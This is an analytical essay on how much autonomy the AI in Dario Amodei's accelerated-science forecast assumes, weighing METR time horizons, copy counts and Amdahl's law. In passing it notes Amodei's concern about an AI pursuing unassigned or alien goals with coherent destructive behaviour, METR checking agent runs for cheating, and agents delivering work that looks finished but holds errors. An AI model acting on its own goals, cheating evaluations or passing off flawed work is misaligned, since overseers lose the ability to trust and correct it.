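# How much AI autonomy the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" forecast of faster science assumes

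## The forecast and the kind of AI it presupposes

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what the world might gain from advanced AI if everything goes well. Amodei expects AI to compress into 5 to 10 years the progress in biology and medicine that human biologists would otherwise have made over the next 50 to 100. This is the essay's central claim about science, and he extends it to neuroscience. He calls the result the "compressed 21st century". The forecast assumes an AI much more capable than any that existed in 2024, which he calls "powerful AI" and sums up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

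The forecast's 5 to 10 years start when powerful AI arrives, so it has no fixed calendar date. Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer, and his essay sets that question aside. On what he calls an aggressive timeline, the medical results would come 7 to 12 years after he wrote, between late 2031 and late 2036. If powerful AI arrives in 2040 instead, the same forecast puts those results between 2045 and 2050, and nothing that happens before 2040 counts against it.

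Amodei bases his figures on a guess that powerful AI could raise the rate of major biological discoveries at least tenfold, which would fit 50 years of progress into 5, or 100 into 10. He applies the multiplier loosely. For neuroscience he writes of 100 years of progress in 5 to 10, which is ten to twenty times the old pace. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, an idea he admits may sound absurd, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, because experiments take time and some cannot begin until others have finished.

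Progress here means what human scientists would have achieved without AI, which nobody will ever observe. Amodei suggests looking at what the twentieth century achieved, or asking what "10 CRISPRs and 50 CAR-Ts" would bring. (CRISPR is a technique for editing genes in living organisms, and CAR-T is a therapy that reprograms immune cells to attack a disease.) These comparisons convey the scale well enough, but they would not settle whether 40 or 60 years' worth of progress had happened.

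### Models, agents and copies

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, is a program that developers train on enormous amounts of text. It first learns to predict which words come next, and further training turns it into a system that answers questions, writes code and follows instructions. This training produces a large set of numbers. Anyone who has those numbers and enough hardware can run many copies of the model at once, all with the same abilities but each with its own task and material. A company therefore needs only more computer time to add a copy, whereas a university that wants a second biologist has to train one from the start.

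An agent is a language model that works in a loop. Software gives the model tools to run a program, search the web or send an order to a supplier, and feeds the result back to it. The model then chooses the next step, and the loop continues until the task succeeds or fails. A person sets the task and the system works out the steps, whereas the user of an ordinary chatbot reads each answer and decides what to ask next.

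Amodei expects powerful AI to resemble today's language models in form, though it might have a different architecture or consist of several interacting models. He defines it by six properties.

| Property | What Amodei asks for | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics and engineering | Ability |
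| Interfaces | Everything a person working remotely can use (text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard, internet), with more skill than the most capable humans | Ability, and the means to act |
| Long tasks | Completes tasks of hours, days or weeks on its own, as a smart employee would, asking for clarification where necessary | Autonomy |
| Equipment | No body, but control of existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | The means to act |
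| Copies and speed | Millions of copies on the computers that trained the model, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | Number and speed |
| Division of labour | Copies work separately on unrelated tasks, or together as human colleagues would | Number, and autonomy |

Only the property about long tasks explicitly describes autonomy, but several of the others assume it. Under interfaces, Amodei includes ordering materials, directing experiments and giving instructions to people, which are things an employee does without supervision. Running millions of copies also requires autonomy, because if a million copies each needed five minutes of a person's attention every hour, they would occupy more than 80,000 people at any given moment.

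The six properties need not arrive together. Amodei estimated that AI systems already had the speed in 2024, when they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. He expected the computing clusters for millions of copies by about 2027. He describes no test for deciding when all six hold, so observers could disagree about when the 5 to 10 years begin. One could count from when a model outperforms Nobel laureates on hard problems, and another from when it also finishes a research project of several weeks without help.

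Amodei argues that AI in biology should be pictured as a "virtual biologist" that does nearly everything biologists do, including designing and running experiments. It would control laboratory robots or tell people what to do, as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. He says the most common misconception he meets is confusing this with AI as a tool for analysing data. The tenfold rate is his guess for AI that runs the research, and he makes no comparable estimate for AI that only helps with it.

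### What Amodei expects for health

Amodei predicts reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, though fast-evolving strains, such as drug-resistant hospital strains, might be exceptions. Better embryo screening would prevent most genetic disease, and a safer descendant of CRISPR may cure most of it in people already born. He predicts that Alzheimer's will be preventable but warns that existing damage may be very difficult to reverse. He groups diabetes, obesity, heart disease and autoimmune disease in a catch-all entry and predicts improved treatment for them. He thinks most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction, can probably be cured, though cases involving differences in brain anatomy would be harder. He also expects people to gain control over their weight, appearance and reproduction, which he calls "biological freedom".

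Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for decades, so Amodei reasons that human science is on track to eliminate most cancer this century. He adds that reductions of 95 per cent or more in both deaths and new cases seem possible, with some rare cancers remaining. At 2 per cent a year, the death rate would fall by about 64 per cent in 50 years and 87 per cent in 100, and would take almost 150 years to fall by 95 per cent. The cancer forecast therefore requires somewhat more than a century of progress at the old rate, unless human progress would have sped up anyway.

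The boldest item is a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150. Life expectancy rose from roughly 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, so Amodei calls another doubling "on trend". This seems the weakest argument on the list because, as he notes, the earlier gain came from preventing premature deaths, mostly in childhood, which raises the average without slowing ageing. He also points out that certain drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent, and that some turtles live for 200 years. He grants that researchers might double the lifespan within the 5 to 10 years and not know it yet, since nobody would have had time to live that long.

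Amodei treats discovery and access separately in the essay. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and says this would take a huge effort.

He hedges the whole forecast. He writes that the essay is guesswork, though "educated and useful" if he succeeds. He says that he used no rigorous methodology for the medical list, that it will almost certainly prove wrong in the details, and that he does not know whether the world he describes is realistic. These hedges apply more to the particulars than to the scale, because the list is meant to convey how radical a change people should expect.

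Amodei also assumes, but discusses only briefly, that the AI is aligned, meaning roughly that it pursues what people intend and respects the limits they set. He writes that aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get faster results, and that unaligned AI belongs in a discussion of risks. So the forecast needs AI that researchers can both leave alone and trust for weeks, and a developer could achieve one without the other.

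### How the claim has changed since 2024

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Amodei made his lifespan prediction conditional on two assumptions. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*, he reasoned that if AI can shrink a century of biology to 5 to 10 years, and if doubling the human lifespan would otherwise take a century, then doubling it in 5 to 10 years is "not at all crazy".

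Amodei repeated the six-part definition almost word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay about risks, but his timing changed. In October 2024 he said powerful AI "could" come as early as 2026. In January 2026 he gave it a decent chance of arriving within one to two years and a very strong chance within the next few. The earliest date had slipped by about a year, while his confidence had grown. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, which is enough to cover the slip.

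Amodei's confidence rested partly on AI's role in its own development. He thought AI might be one to two years from one generation autonomously building the next. He cited METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, on the autonomy of existing systems. METR had found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50 per cent reliability, whereas the definition of powerful AI includes tasks that take "weeks". Even if powerful AI were one or two years away, Amodei thought many of its consequences for society might take a few years longer.

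Anthropic released Claude Science, a platform for the life sciences, in June 2026, according to BioCentury's *Mapping AI giants' bets across the biopharma tech stack* (2026). At a science event that month, Amodei reportedly said he did not expect the compression within two years. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*, he told the health news outlet STAT in July that AI was not yet producing ten years' worth of progress every year, and he named as obstacles the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it and the infrastructure around research.

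These remarks don't retract the forecast, since on his own terms the forecast period had not yet begun. Researchers' limited skill at using AI holds back progress only as long as researchers have to operate it. A virtual biologist that planned and ran its own projects would depend on that skill far less, so this obstacle is at least partly a lack of AI autonomy.

In August, Amodei restated the forecast in a post on X, answering critics who found his public messages too negative. According to Business Today, he gave the same numbers as in 2024, at least ten times the rate of discovery and 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He said Anthropic expected early signs of progress in biology and medicine in the coming months. He also recalled that his father had died of hepatitis C a few years before drugs that cure around 95 per cent of patients became available. He argued that marketing campaigns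 promising a cure for cancer would not win the public's trust, and Kalinic, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*, quotes him as calling such talk "more a cliché than it is inspiring".

Three months later, Amodei went further than the cliché in a 42-minute video that Anthropic released on 10 November 2026 for investors ahead of its initial public offering. *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* (Ramesh, 2026) quotes him as saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Most of Anthropic's own work on medicines had not yet reached tests in humans. Financial Express' *'Cancer, Alzheimer's will be relics of the past'* reports that elsewhere in the video he says "if we do this right" of a coming "age of miracles", but that condition concerns how companies handle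 the risks of AI, not when powerful AI arrives.

EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the essay tied its timeline to the arrival of powerful AI and set a separate aim for each disease. The medical claim now goes further than those aims. The essay aimed for better treatment of heart disease, whereas the newer claim makes it a relic. The essay also aimed to prevent Alzheimer's, which would do little for people who already have it, and allowed that some cancers might persist.

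The forecast date has hardly changed. Less than a decade from November 2026 means before November 2036, and the aggressive timeline in the 2024 essay also ended in late 2036. But the 2024 date depended on powerful AI arriving early, while in the November video, speaking to people his company was asking to buy shares, Amodei simply says what he thinks will happen. If the work takes the full ten years, powerful AI would have to exist already. If it takes five, powerful AI would have to arrive by late 2031, which is compatible with what he wrote in January. The November forecast is therefore roughly the old one with an early arrival assumed.

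Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of the drug company Vertex, called the claim that AI could cure 90 per cent of human diseases within seven years "complete BS". Ramesh sets the remark beside the video, but Amodei does not make that claim in the sentence about the four diseases or in the 2024 essay, where seven years is only the lower end of the aggressive timeline.

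## What working alone for hours, days or weeks means

In Amodei's definition, powerful AI does tasks that take hours, days or weeks "autonomously, in the way a smart employee would, asking for clarification as necessary". But employers grant some kinds of autonomy and withhold others. An employee might work for a month before anyone looks at the result but have no say in the method, or choose every method but none of the projects, and in either case might not be allowed to spend the company's money or give orders to colleagues. Amodei is clear about some of these kinds of autonomy and vague about others.

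Amodei is most explicit about how long the AI works unattended, but even that isn't fixed, because the AI can stop to ask for clarification. An employee who spends three weeks on a project and asks her manager a question every morning has worked alone for only a day at a time. Amodei doesn't say how often a smart employee asks questions, and the frequency matters when the AI works at 10 to 100 times human speed. An AI that asked one question for every eight hours' worth of human work would stop every 48 minutes at the lower speed and about every five minutes at the higher one. If the manager took an hour to reply, the AI could have done 10 to 100 hours' worth of human work in that time. So either the questions are rare, or the AI has other work to do while it waits.

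It also seems clear that the AI would choose its own methods, mostly because Amodei expects it to design experiments. Working unattended for a long time doesn't imply this. A program that compares genomes can run for two weeks on a procedure somebody else wrote, and few people would call it autonomous.

The forecast is less clear about who chooses the goals. People give powerful AI its tasks, but tasks vary enormously in how much they leave open. "Test whether these 200 compounds bind to this protein" leaves almost nothing to choose, whereas "find a way to prevent Alzheimer's" leaves hundreds of smaller goals, and picking those is most of what senior scientists mean by choosing a research direction. Amodei doesn't say how broad the tasks would be. With millions of copies at work, people could hardly write every assignment, so the forecast probably assumes that they set broad aims and the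 AI works out the rest.

In 2024 Amodei uses "autonomy" to mean finishing assigned work unsupervised. In his 2026 essay he uses it for something quite different, an AI acting on goals that nobody assigned, which he treats as a danger. Under the heading "autonomy risks", he asks what goals the country of geniuses would have, and he allows for anything from complete obedience to strange and alien motives. He does connect the two meanings, because models become more coherent over long periods as they learn to complete longer tasks, and he worries about destructive behaviour that is also coherent and persistent.

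Amodei lists ordering materials and directing people among the things the AI can do, but the ability to order materials doesn't include the authority to spend money. He leaves open who sets the spending limit and who decides when two projects need the same microscope. A laboratory could have an AI that fits the whole definition and still require a signature on each order. This might be prudent, but a virtual biologist that waited a day for each signature would lose much of its speed advantage.

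### The virtual biologist and the data-analysis tool

Amodei's virtual biologist has some of this authority, while the data-analysis tool he contrasts it with has none. A scientist using such a tool chooses the question, designs the experiment, provides the data and decides what the answer means for the next experiment. The virtual biologist makes most of those decisions itself, and people carry out its instructions rather than direct its steps.

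Amodei's comparison with a principal investigator (the head of a laboratory) directing graduate students slightly overstates the AI's role. Principal investigators also decide what their group studies, apply for grants, hire people and answer for misconduct, but Amodei's comparison uses only their role in directing experiments. Graduate students, for their part, do more than carry out instructions. A good one notices when a reagent has gone bad or a plan makes no sense, and objects. Amodei treats laboratory robots and human staff as two ways of getting the same experiments done, but human staff would catch some of the AI's mistakes, so an AI that directs robots would need to be more reliable.

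Researchers have already built systems that fill parts of this role. Biohub's *AI-built 'scientists' get the job done quickly* describes the Virtual Lab, a 2025 project of Chan Zuckerberg Biohub San Francisco and Stanford University. A user creates an AI "Principal Investigator", which assembles and directs a team of other AI agents with different specialities. They plan research and run virtual experiments, and people can check the results in a real laboratory.

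In February 2026, Anthropic announced partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Fortune (2026) reported that their laboratories were using agents built on Claude for analysis, annotation and coordination. Jonah Cool, who leads Anthropic's life-science partnerships, told the magazine that Amodei's essay had inspired him. The partners' early use of Claude for analysis and annotation is nevertheless much closer to the tool that Amodei rejects than to the virtual biologist he describes.

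### Human time and machine time

"Weeks" could refer to a person's time or to the AI's. If a task takes a person a 40-hour week, an AI working at 10 times human speed would finish it in 4 hours, and one working at 100 times human speed would finish it in 24 minutes. If the AI itself runs for a week without stopping, it works for 168 hours and does what would take a person 1,680 to 16,800 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is between ten months and more than eight years of full-time work, or 42 to 420 times as much as the 40-hour task.

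Amodei probably means the time a person would need for the work, since he compares the AI to an employee and lists speed as a separate property, but he never says so. The forecast itself seems to require the larger figures. A doctoral project in biology takes a person several years, so an AI that led such projects would have to keep a line of research coherent over thousands of hours' worth of human work, even if other copies did many of the tasks.

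A laboratory experiment can take a week while cells grow but need only an hour of thought. An AI that started one and came back only to read the results would have worked unattended for a week, but the work would have demanded very little of it.

### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measurements of task autonomy are based on how long tasks take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that an AI completes successfully half the time. OpenAI's o3, for instance, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

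METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it measures a model's time horizon. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on tasks from those fields. For most tasks, the official length is the geometric mean time of their successful attempts. METR then gives a model the tools it needs to work as an agent, runs it six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating. It fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating the chance of success to task length. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, and METR reads off an 80 per cent horizon in the same way.

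The time horizon measures how much consecutive human labour an AI can replace, and METR (2026) has warned against reading it as the length of time an AI can work independently. Agents that succeed usually finish several times faster than people do. Because the labour must be consecutive, METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, but counts a long debugging job, in which each repair exposes a new fault, as one long task. The horizon is therefore a reasonable match for the human-time reading of Amodei's sentence. It has little to do with how often an agent needs to ask for help, because METR writes its tasks to be self-contained and well specified.

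By early 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's tasks to measure their horizons precisely. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the model Amodei had cited, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its estimate for the successor, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, advised against taking that figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because the suite had few very long tasks and METR had often estimated how long they take humans instead of measuring it. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that METR can estimate a model's horizon only if the model fails some tasks, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it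 warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The estimated horizons also depend on the analysis. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, varied the treatment of the times people took on the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any one model's horizon.

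Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The failure to design useful evaluations is directly relevant to whether AI can choose good methods, because designing an evaluation resembles designing an experiment much more than fixing a program does.

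### From a time horizon to a chance of success

A 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours tells us little by itself about a task of a week. Ord (2025), a researcher at the University of Oxford, offered a simple way to get from one to the other in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Suppose a long task consists of many steps, any of which can ruin the whole, and that the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human work the task contains. An agent's chances then decay like a radioactive element, and its 50 per cent horizon is the half-life:

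success = 2^(−t/T)

Here t is the length of the task and T is the 50 per cent horizon, both in human working time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work.

An agent with a 16-hour horizon would therefore finish a 40-hour task about 18 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of finishing it, the agent would need a horizon of about 124 hours. The table applies the same formula to both readings of "a week", starting from 16 hours and assuming that horizons keep doubling every four to seven months.

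| Task | Human working hours | Horizon needed for 80% success | Doublings from 16 hours | Time on trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's working week | 40 | 124 hours | 3.0 | 12 to 21 months |
| A week of running at 10 times human speed | 1,680 | About 5,200 hours | 8.3 | About 3 to 5 years |
| A week of running at 100 times human speed | 16,800 | About 52,000 hours | 11.7 | About 4 to 7 years |

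Even if the trend continues, the ambiguity in "weeks" therefore shifts the date by several years. I wouldn't put much weight on the lower rows, because they extrapolate far beyond any task METR has used. Some doublings may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

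The 18 per cent figure is also uncertain. If the true horizon differs from 16 hours by up to ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 in either direction, the same formula gives anything from 2 to 47 per cent.

Ord no longer believes that the failure rate is constant. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added a second number, k, to the model:

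success = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

When k is 1, this is the old formula. When k is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values around 0.6 for AI agents, and k changed little as the models improved. With k at 0.6, the agent with a 16-hour horizon finishes the 40-hour task about 30 per cent of the time instead of 18. But to finish it 80 per cent of the time, an agent needs a horizon of about 265 hours, more than twice the earlier figure.

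OpenAI's records of its own research give a rough independent check. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. Tasks in the second group are about twice as long, so a constant failure rate predicts that agents would complete 46 per cent squared, or 21 per cent, of them. In March the estimates were 23 and 13 per cent, and the same calculation predicts 5 per cent for the longer tasks. In both months the agents did better on the longer tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, which fits a k below 1. Researchers may also hand over a long task only when they expect the agent to complete it, which would produce the same pattern.

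A falling failure rate could mean that agents recover from their mistakes, but it could also result from averaging over tasks of different difficulty. Ord pointed out in 2025 that if some tasks are harder per hour than others, the average failure rate across them will fall even when the rate within each task is constant. METR's data suggest that tasks differ a great deal. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded on every attempt at roughly a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours and failed every attempt at another third. If the constant-rate formula described every task, GPT-5 would succeed on all six attempts at fewer than 7 per cent of them, and fail all six at fewer than 7 per cent.

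So an 18 per cent success rate could mean that an agent can reliably do some week-long projects and can't do most of the others at all. This matters for an AI with many copies. If failures were independent, ten copies attempting the same 40-hour task would have an 86 per cent chance of at least one success, provided someone could tell which copy had succeeded. But if the task is beyond the model, all ten copies would fail.

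People's success rate falls even more slowly as tasks get longer. Hamilton's k for humans is about 0.37, which with the same 16-hour horizon would give a 38 per cent chance of success on the 40-hour task. Ord warns that the human data mix people of different ability, which also flattens the curve. Nobody yet knows whether employees are really better than agents at rescuing a long project that has gone wrong.

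The models' estimates differ most for very reliable work. For the agent with a 16-hour horizon, a constant failure rate gives a 99 per cent horizon of about 14 minutes, while a k of 0.6 gives less than one minute. METR's logistic curve gives a 99 per cent horizon about 20 times as long as Hamilton's model does, and Ord says the data are not enough to decide between them. If a virtual biologist had to get nearly every unsupervised project right, we could not tell from time horizons how close AI was to that standard.

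### Why software tasks may not predict laboratory research

The evidence so far comes from work at a computer, and even there METR's benchmark seems to overstate what agents can do. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares time horizons with records of real work at AI companies. He calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's benchmark to the same models gives tasks 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the project, and an expert who knows it might be up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, the benchmark's task lengths would still be three to four times as long as Naam's.

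The success rate also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that people often have to supervise agents closely because work that looks finished contains mistakes. If someone must check a week's work line by line, the AI has saved less labour than its time horizon suggests.

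Biology is even further from the benchmark. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends from different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. An AI that can do 16-hour programming tasks might have a horizon in experimental biology of 16 hours, or of ten minutes. The similar trends are more encouraging for Amodei's forecast, since a field that starts far behind can reach the same horizon later if its horizon doubles just as fast.

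Expecting similar progress in scientific research assumes that the training methods used for coding and mathematics will work there too. Much of the recent progress in those two fields comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. A computer can check in seconds whether a program passes its tests, so a model can practise an enormous number of times. Nobody can check that quickly whether a line of research on Alzheimer's was worth pursuing. By comparison, METR's staff could read the evaluations that models designed and reject them the same week.

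Laboratory mistakes can also be hard to undo. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges between its benchmark and real work: a computer can score every task, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks penalise a mistake heavily. An agent that breaks a program can usually restore the earlier version, but it can't replace a patient's only tissue sample after contaminating it. Biologists also share equipment, compete for samples, and may disagree about whether an experiment worked. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will transform the economy. This seems too strong, because even without serious consequences for mistakes, long programming tasks test planning and the correction of errors, which a virtual biologist would need.

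The waiting involved in laboratory work might help the AI, because a time horizon counts only working time. A three-month experiment may contain only 40 hours of work, which makes it a one-week task in METR's terms. But during those hours the AI would have to make a few decisions on little evidence, such as which cells to use and when to give up, and it might not learn for weeks that one of them was wrong.

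## What millions of fast copies can and cannot speed up

A three-month experiment with 40 hours of work would still take most of three months if an AI did that work in seconds. Fast copies can shorten only the thinking, and more copies help only if there are enough separate tasks. Amodei gives figures of millions of copies and 10 to 100 times human speed, but he explains them only briefly.

### Where the figures come from

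The number of copies depends on the computers that trained the model, because the company can use them to run copies once training ends. Companies train models on trillions of tokens (pieces of words, each about three-quarters of a word long) within a few months. Suppose a company trained its model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, or about 3.5 million tokens a second. Running a model takes roughly a third as much arithmetic per token as training it, so the same chips could in principle generate about 10 million tokens a second. If each copy produces 50 tokens a second, that is enough for about 200,000 copies. The real number would probably be lower, because chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than when training a model.

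Other estimates are much larger. *Counting AGIs*, which collects them, quotes Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as expecting 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6, and Leopold Aschenbrenner as expecting perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents".

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, published in late 2025 by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, gives a more detailed estimate. It concluded that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. One digital worker does as much as a person does in an eight-hour day, on tasks the AI can do at all. Epoch estimated that OpenAI's models generated about 19 trillion tokens a day and divided this by the number of tokens in a day's human work.

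Most of the difficulty is in estimating how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day, which would give OpenAI 80 million digital workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for software tasks that take people an hour. At that rate, OpenAI would have 2.4 to 24 million.

Amodei's copies are faster than these workers and run around the clock. A copy at 10 times human speed would do 240 hours of human work a day, as much as 30 digital workers. Epoch's 7 million workers are therefore equivalent to only about 230,000 such copies. However, Epoch counted only the chips that OpenAI used to run its models, about 44 per cent of the total. All of OpenAI's chips could have run about 530,000 copies at 10 times human speed, or 53,000 at 100 times.

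OpenAI's spending on computing roughly doubled in the year to mid-2025, according to Epoch AI. Two more doublings would be enough to run about 2 million copies at 10 times human speed by 2027, if newer models cost no more to run. In October 2026, Jason Li and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI wrote that the buildout of AI computing could support more agents than the United States has workers. So millions of copies by 2027 seems plausible at 10 times human speed, but optimistic at 100 times.

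Amodei based the range of speeds on how quickly models read and write. He added that larger models tend to run slower and better chips speed them up, and that the two effects had roughly cancelled out. This still seems about right. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra* gives output speeds of 52 and 104 tokens a second for the two 2026 models. At those speeds they would write a 500-word page in about 13 and 6 seconds, somewhat faster than the 20 seconds he gave in 2024. A person who takes half an hour to write the page is more than 100 times slower.

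But comparing the models with human writing overstates their advantage, because the same two models are only about 6 and 12 times faster than human thought. They may also need far more words than a person to solve a problem. At 52 tokens a second, the 100,000 to a million tokens that GPT-5 used on a task that takes a person an hour would take between half an hour and more than five hours. METR found that successful agents usually finish several times faster than people, which suggests that the lower token counts are more typical, but this is still less than ten times faster. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid progress, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6 per cent of its computing power to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Each copy would produce 500 words a second, roughly 6 to 13 times as fast as the two 2026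 models.

In his 2026 essay, Amodei uses a larger number in a thought experiment, without deriving it from any estimate of hardware. He asks the reader to imagine how a major state's national security adviser would assess a literal country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, that appears around 2027. He writes that AI can operate hundreds of times faster than people, but he assumes this country takes only ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. Working around the clock at ten times human speed, the 50 million would do the work of 1.5 billion full-time employees, nearly 100 times what Epoch's central estimate implies for all of OpenAI's chips in 2025.

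A security adviser would still worry about a tenth as many copies. The exact number may not matter much for medicine either, because beyond some point the copies would mostly be waiting for experiments.

### Latency, throughput and Amdahl's law

Latency is the time one project takes from start to finish, and throughput is the number of projects that finish each year. When projects start and finish at a steady rate, the two are related simply:

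throughput = projects under way / latency

If laboratories have 100 projects under way and each takes five years, 20 finish every year. To finish 200 a year, the laboratories could run 1,000 projects at once or complete each one in six months. Both produce the same number of discoveries, but only shorter projects help someone waiting for a particular result. Additional copies let laboratories run more projects, while faster thinking shortens each project, but only up to a point.

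Amdahl's law gives the limit. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that they can share, and the same reasoning applies to any job of which only a part gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. Take a ten-year project in which scientists spend four years thinking, analysing and writing, and six years waiting for experiments, so that p is 0.4. If that work becomes 100 times faster (s = 100), the four years shrink to about two weeks, but the project still takes 6.04 years, a speed-up of 1.66 times. At 10 times faster, the low end of Amodei's range, it would take 6.4 years, only about four months longer than at the high end.

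| Years of waiting in a ten-year project | Length with thinking 10 times faster | Length with thinking 100 times faster | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.2 years | 8.02 years | 1.25 |
| 6 | 6.4 years | 6.04 years | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.7 years | 3.07 years | 3.33 |
| 1 | 1.9 years | 1.09 years | 10 |

Faster thinking alone could speed up a project tenfold only if waiting took up no more than a tenth of the original time. That might be true of mathematics or some software research, but it seems very unlikely for work with mice.

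The law treats the waiting time as fixed, which is too pessimistic if the AI also has better judgement than the people it replaces. Amodei notes that AI may design better experiments and learn more from the first round, so that the second can focus on the important questions. Suppose the six years of waiting are six one-year rounds of experiments. An AI that needed only three rounds would finish in just over three years, whereas faster thinking alone could not bring the total below six. This gain depends on good judgement about experiments, which is the ability that time horizons provide the least evidence about.

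Robots might shorten each round of experiments. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter argues that even if experiments must run one after another, human-like robots could speed them up at least tenfold. This is plausible where the delay comes from people, who sleep, make mistakes and leave samples in the freezer over the weekend. But robots can't make cells divide or mice age faster, and Amodei says this kind of delay may be irreducible.

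### Why ten times and not a hundred

Amodei's main answer to the problem of waiting is to run more projects at once. He grants that some discoveries must be complete before others can begin, but he thinks that many, perhaps most, are independent. This is a claim about the history of biology, so we can't use Amdahl's law to test it. If he is right, ten times as many projects could finish each year, even with a five-year delay on each.

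The same argument explains why Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in ten but doubts 100 years in one, although both are a hundredfold speedup. Experiments and new hardware take a roughly constant amount of time, and researchers have to repeat them some minimum number of times to learn what they can't deduce. Those repetitions could fill a whole year but only part of a decade. To fit a century of progress into one year, he writes, a lot would have to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of microscopes and expensive laboratory facilities.

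A simple illustration makes the size of this effect clearer. Suppose every project takes L years, AI starts m times as many projects each year as people did, and the older projects finish on schedule. After T years, where T is at least L, the discoveries amount to this many ordinary years' worth:

L + m(T − L)

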